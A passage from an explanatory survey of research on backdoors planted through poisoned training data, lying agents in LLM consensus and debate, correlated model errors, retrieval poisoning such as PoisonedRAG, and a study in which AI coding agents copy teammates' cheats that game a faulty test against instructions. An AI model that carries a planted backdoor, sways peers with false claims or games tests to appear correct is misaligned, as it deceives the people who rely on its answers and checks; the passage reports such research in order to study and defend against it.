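Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a partly trained model. They found it again in *fine-tuning*, the later training on selected examples that turns a language model into an assistant, when they planted a tendency to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack worked.

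A likely explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so the false documents, though a tiny fraction of the training data, provide all the evidence about what should follow it.

Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that follows, and further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors through three later stages of training, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its runs with the lowest shares of false text were not repeated, so chance may have affected their results.

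Other work in 2026 supports the view that the number of false examples matters, but not a universal figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) studied AI agents that secretly use a software tool when they see a trigger. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 false examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000, and the share of false examples didn't predict success. However, the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, much less than in the earlier fine-tuning tests.

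*ToxScreen* (2026) found that success also depended on the behaviour and the model, with no clear pattern. A backdoor that caused classification errors worked almost every time in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. That Llama model was among the most vulnerable to a backdoor that stopped models refusing harmful requests.

### What a percentage guarantee covers

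The share of false data still matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text. This loss was roughly proportional to βᵃ, where β is the corrupted share of the text. The exponent a depended on the model's size and training time.

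They prove that if corruption changes the training objective smoothly, the exponent a should normally be 2, so a tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which suggests that this assumption fails. They obtained lower exponents in a simplified model where rare examples carry much of the information. With one setting of that model, a is 1/2 when the amount of data grows in step with the size of the model, and 1 when data are far more plentiful. When a is 1/2, reducing the corrupted share to a hundredth of its original level would reduce the damage only to a tenth.

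Bounds like β²A² and βζ²/μ also concern average performance, which 250 documents among millions barely affect. A backdoored model can satisfy such a bound and perform normally on ordinary text while the attacker controls what it does after the trigger. If the training text doubles and the attacker still needs only 250 documents, the attacker's share of the data, β, halves, but the attack is no harder.

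A guarantee against backdoors would have to either limit the number of false documents, t, or apply separately to each context in which the model might behave differently, and both are difficult. A training method that ignored anything supported by only a few hundred documents would also lose rare but true information, much as a trimmed mean discards the engineer's warning about the cracked valve.

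Defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the false documents before training, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. In a test on 10,007 calls, the detection system in *SilentCall* caught every hidden tool call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones.

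## Groups of language models and systems that combine retrieved documents

A trained language model may be one of several participants that answer a question together. Developers combine models for the same reason that radio engineers add sensors. Unlike a sensor, a model can send an argument along with its answer, and the other models may change their answers after reading it. A model can also answer the same question differently on different days, and it may fail to follow a procedure even when nobody is trying to make it fail. Models trained on similar text tend to share faults, so ten of them may be worth far fewer than ten independent participants.

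### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of models a very simple task, agreeing on a number. Each *agent* (a model acting as a participant) started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it read the others' proposals and reasons, made a new proposal and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

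Without liars, a short computer program could do this in one round by having everyone adopt the smallest number. The Qwen3 models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games in which nobody lied. The 14-billion-parameter version succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the 8-billion-parameter version in 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Warning the larger model that liars might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

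Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest agents. The liars could propose anything but had to send the same message to everyone. Even one liar made success much rarer. Groups that failed usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a false number. The stopping rule may be part of the reason. With four liars among 12 agents, the two-thirds majority needed to stop is eight votes, so if the liars never vote to stop, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going.

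With 51 possible numbers, a protocol can guarantee that the answer comes from an honest participant only if there are more than 51 participants for each liar. No protocol could therefore have guaranteed success against even one liar in nine. But this limit made little difference here, because the agents rarely agreed at all.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) set an easier standard, requiring only that the honest agents end with the same number, whatever it was. The tests used 15 honest copies of a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters and added liars, some pushing the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Agreement is possible when more than two-thirds of participants are honest, so 15 honest agents should be able to withstand seven liars, but these agents often failed with two. In one set of tests, they agreed in seven of ten games with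 no liars, one of ten with two liars and three of ten with four.

Anand and Pappas then added a program that filtered the latest proposals before each agent saw them. It removed the most extreme proposals, as many from each end as there were liars. With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly every game.

The filter also worked when the designers overestimated the number of liars. With six proposals removed from each end, the agents agreed in all ten games played with each number of liars (zero, two and four). Without the filter, they agreed in six, three and two games, respectively. The filter probably helped even when nobody lied because it left each model with a tighter cluster of numbers to follow.

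The filter kept working with more than seven liars. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the theoretical limit is for the worst possible liars, and these pushed towards the extremes without knowing that a filter would remove them. Anand and Pappas point out that a liar who stayed within the range of honest proposals could evade the filter, as the Barclays submitters did with Libor. The standard for success was also low, since agents that always answered 25 would have met it. The experiment tests whether models can carry out a procedure, but ordinary code carries out one this simple more dependably than a small model does.

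### Why another experiment found models more reliable

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*. They compared groups of seven language models with groups of seven "traditional" agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly. The traditional groups failed once more than two or three members were malicious. The groups of models answered most school mathematics questions correctly even when six of the seven were malicious.

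The difference is partly due to the task. A model can work out a mathematics problem on its own and may recognize a good solution. In the number game, no proposal is better than another, so an agent can base its choice only on what the others are doing.

The "malicious" agents also weren't lying; they were copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o mini used as the honest agent. In the mathematics test with all seven agents linked to one another, 63% of the first answers were correct. If six of the seven agents had always lied, at most 14% could have been correct. Even if the honest agent got every question right, the "malicious" ones must have been right at least 57% of the time. They could also change their answers after reading a better solution, which a committed liar would not do.

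Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions for each task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Their results suggest that a good model can correct several weaker ones that are trying to help, but provide little evidence about what happens when the other models try to mislead it.

### Stated and judged confidence

The same paper proposes a voting method based on confidence. Each agent gives its answer a confidence between 0 and 1 and adopts the answers of more confident neighbours. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one example, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, so the group answers 6.

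The method works well if agents report low confidence when they are wrong, but a liar can claim to be certain. A second version uses a separate program to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. This is harder to fake, but it requires access to every participant's internals, which a group is unlikely to have if the models belong to different owners.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the method that relies on stated confidence against liars who always claimed a confidence of 1. They compared it with a method in which each agent itself scores the other agents' answers and its own. The agent discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

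The table gives the accuracy of the strongest honest agents in groups of seven agents that could all communicate with each other. The groups in the first two rows also included two weaker honest models.

| Strong honest agents | Questions | Liars | Before communication | After, stated confidence | After, judged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | school competition mathematics | 1 | 81% | 50% | 78% |
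| GPT-5 | common sense | 1 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | advanced competition mathematics | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Greater capability did not protect the honest agents, because the stated-confidence rule required them to defer to whichever agent claimed to be surest. In the last row, the four honest agents were right every time before they communicated, so a plain majority vote at that point would have been right on every question. Both methods therefore made the group less accurate. Judging also requires many more model calls than voting. By Lee and colleagues' formula, seven agents and six rounds require 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a vote.

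A receiver can filter out bad answers only if it can recognize them. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer. Their liars made little effort to be convincing, since they only repeated answers from a weaker model. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that, against a skilled persuader, filters based on stated or judged confidence recovered only part of the accuracy the group had lost, whereas training the agents to hold on to their answers restored nearly all of it.

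### One agent that keeps arguing for a wrong answer

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own answers over multiple rounds, usually finishing with a vote. There is no judge to decide between two sides, unlike in the AI debates designed for checking difficult work, so an agent's arguments matter only through their effect on the other agents.

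Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, studied how one fixed-claim liar affects a five-round debate among three agents. They gave the liar a plausible wrong answer to each question and told it to defend that answer confidently, without checking it or expressing doubt. When all three agents were honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B, their accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 42% in the last round. Replacing one copy with an honest agent based on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, raised accuracy to 71%. When the gpt-oss-120b agent argued for wrong answers instead, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 22%.

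Adding an outside model could therefore raise accuracy by 29 percentage points or lower it by 20. On these figures, adding one raises expected accuracy as long as the chance that it is hostile is below 29/49, or about 59%. Few designers would knowingly accept a risk close to that, but the calculation shows how little three copies of the same model gain from talking to one another. When the Llama copies changed their answers after the first exchange, 89% of the changes led to a wrong answer.

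The effect of a liar also depended on the honest agents' model and the subject. In a second set of tests, the liar used the same model as the honest agents. The table covers only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at first, and shows the share that at least one of them got wrong by the end.

| Honest agents and questions | No liar | One liar | One liar and one honest outsider |
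|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

If both honest agents start with the right answer, they outvote the one liar, so a vote taken before debate is always correct. After debating the liar, at least one of the two honest agents in the Llama group no longer gave the right answer on nearly a third of these questions. An honest outsider made the group more robust in all three tests, though part of that improvement may reflect the outsider's own ability, because the last column counts its answers too.

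Debate can lower accuracy even when no agent lies. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), three agents discussed multi-step reasoning questions for one to ten rounds before voting, and accuracy generally fell as the number of rounds rose. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that three rounds of debate made the majority only slightly more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. Debate also led all the agents to agree on a wrong answer more often than when each reconsidered its answer alone. When the debates continued for twelve rounds, the agents' errors became more alike, so their votes carried less independent information.

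Debate among language models tends to strengthen whatever view the majority started with. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that faced a wrong majority did worse, and some models were much less able than others to resist it.

An agent that rarely changes its answer can have the same influence as a liar without being deceptive. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three models that examined pictures of plants and discussed what was wrong with them. Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate of the three and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases. It influenced the others partly because it changed its verdict so rarely. Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as the reason for changing its own verdict.

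*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering are harder to persuade. They also become much more persuasive when the other agents can read their reasoning. Using stronger models may therefore help honest participants resist lies, but also make lying participants more dangerous.

### When models make the same mistake

Agents that vote before they talk cannot sway each other's votes, but they may still share the same faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures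 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same developer agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Suppose five models vote on a question with four options, and only two choose the right answer. If the other three choose different wrong answers, the right answer wins by two votes to one. If two of them agree, a coin toss breaks the tie. If all three agree, the right answer loses. The table assumes that one wrong option is more tempting than the other two and that each mistaken model chooses independently.

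| How often two mistaken models agree | Right answer wins outright | Tie | Right answer loses | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (chance) | 22% | 67% | 11% | 56% |
| 60% | 7% | 50% | 43% | 32% |
| 87% | 1% | 19% | 81% | 10% |

The last row uses a figure from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so some model had the right answer to most of the questions the vote got wrong.

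Models also tend to be wrong about the same questions. A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to repeated attempts at mathematics problems, converts n votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between two participants' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Adding more participants never raises this number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 in this case.

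Researchers have measured ρ for panels of models that judge other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average ρ of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent votes. Among the most accurate judges, ρ was 0.56, so any number of such judges would be worth at most 1.8 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes and that the panel did little or no better than its best member alone.

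Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among answers from the same model, so a thousand answers may be worth fewer than two independent ones. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups the models represented worst.

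Shared errors also limit how far adding models can reduce a vote's error rate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this limit for equally accurate models. Each model has a hidden score, part of which is common to all the models, and is wrong when its score passes a threshold. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and the common part accounts for a tenth of the variation in the scores, a vote among an unlimited number of models is wrong 0.4% of the time. If the common part accounts for half of the variation, the vote is wrong 12% of the time.

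A shared misconception looks just like collusion, so a system designed to tolerate up to four liars in a group of nine models is inadequate if six honest models believe the same falsehood.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent them from making the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their writing. Two texts share many patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. After adjusting for the characters used, the pairs whose writing shared the fewest patterns showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers, meaning agreement beyond what chance would predict, as the pairs whose writing shared the most. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers didn't reveal this difference. The method could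 help a designer choose a more varied panel, but even the least similar pairs showed some excess agreement.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that panels did best when they mixed the most advanced models with models with public parameters. It also suggests using anchors, a small set of questions with known answers, to choose a voting method.

### Cheating that spreads

Most guarantees in this field assume that at most a fixed number, t, of the participants are bad. Among language models, that number can grow, because an honest participant can become a bad one by seeing what another has done.

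In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that passed it. The cheating agent resembles a consistent liar because its code passes the automatic check and falsely appears correct.

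When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of these agents, 94% cheated when the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% cheated when it contained only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

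The agents may have copied the cheat because they took the label as permission, or because they learned from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code always failed. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and showed them no cheat, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents who saw only an empty record. This supports the first explanation. But many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected in the record, which supports the second.

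Catching cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Agents may therefore learn how to cheat from rejected work if a system keeps it where they can read it.

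Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was programmed to cheat and 64 to submit honest work. The other 191 were free to choose. When the honest 64 stayed silent, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later 30% did, which brought the total to about 58 cheaters, including the planted one. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

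A protocol designed to withstand ten bad participants would have stopped being safe during this run. Relying on track records might not help either, since the agents that started cheating had behaved well until then.

Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. When the 64 honest agents posted messages saying the test was faulty, 12% of the free agents, rather than 30%, were cheating after three rounds. In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

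Agents did not always keep cheating when they moved to new work. Those who went on to a second problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, and 32% of the time if the record they saw on the first problem was empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, so the experiments don't show how readily other kinds of dishonesty would spread.

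### Answers from retrieved documents

Many chatbots search the web or a private collection before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The documents are then the participants, and the model is the aggregator. A false document can be consistent, since everyone who opens it reads the same text.

If the model reads all the documents together, one document can have unlimited influence on the answer, much as one extreme report can move a mean. The document might contain a persuasive argument, or instructions to ignore the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. In one version, a program collects keywords from the separate answers and keeps those that occur often enough, and the model writes its final answer from them.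 For some questions, they proved that a small number of false documents could not spoil the answer, whatever those documents contained.

A simple vote shows how such a *certificate* works. Suppose the system retrieves ten documents. The model answers A from seven of them and B from two, and finds no answer in the last. Replacing one document can take at most one vote from A and give one to B. If two documents are replaced with false ones, A still wins five to four at worst. If three are replaced, B can win five to four. The system can therefore certify this answer against two false documents but not three.

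The certificate covers only the effect of false documents on the answer, so if A is a common misconception that seven honest documents repeat, the system will certify it. Answering from each document separately also fails when the answer depends on combining facts from two documents, and it has trouble when only one document contains the answer. If the system ignores documents that don't mention the subject, one false document can decide the result. If it requires support from at least three documents, it will ignore the only page that reports the cracked valve.

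An attacker can defeat the method more easily by publishing the same falsehood on many pages, because each page the system retrieves counts as a vote. False pages are as easy to create as other false identities. The attacker doesn't have to outnumber all the true documents in the collection, because the system reads only the few that best match the question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) found in *PoisonedRAG* that five false texts per question produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time, even in a collection of millions. As with backdoors planted in training data, the number of false documents mattered more than their share of the collection.

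A system can remove near-identical pages or give each publisher only one vote, but an attacker can reword the pages and spread them across many websites. Both defenses also help against honest copying, as when ten news sites reprint one agency's mistake.

Tests have given very different estimates of how often planted web content appears in public chatbots' responses. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* that only 5% of the responses they collected repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the network.

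The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots mostly cited these websites on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. Because the system reads only a few pages, a handful of copies of a planted page may be all it reads on an obscure subject, while on a well-covered one they have to compete with many true pages.
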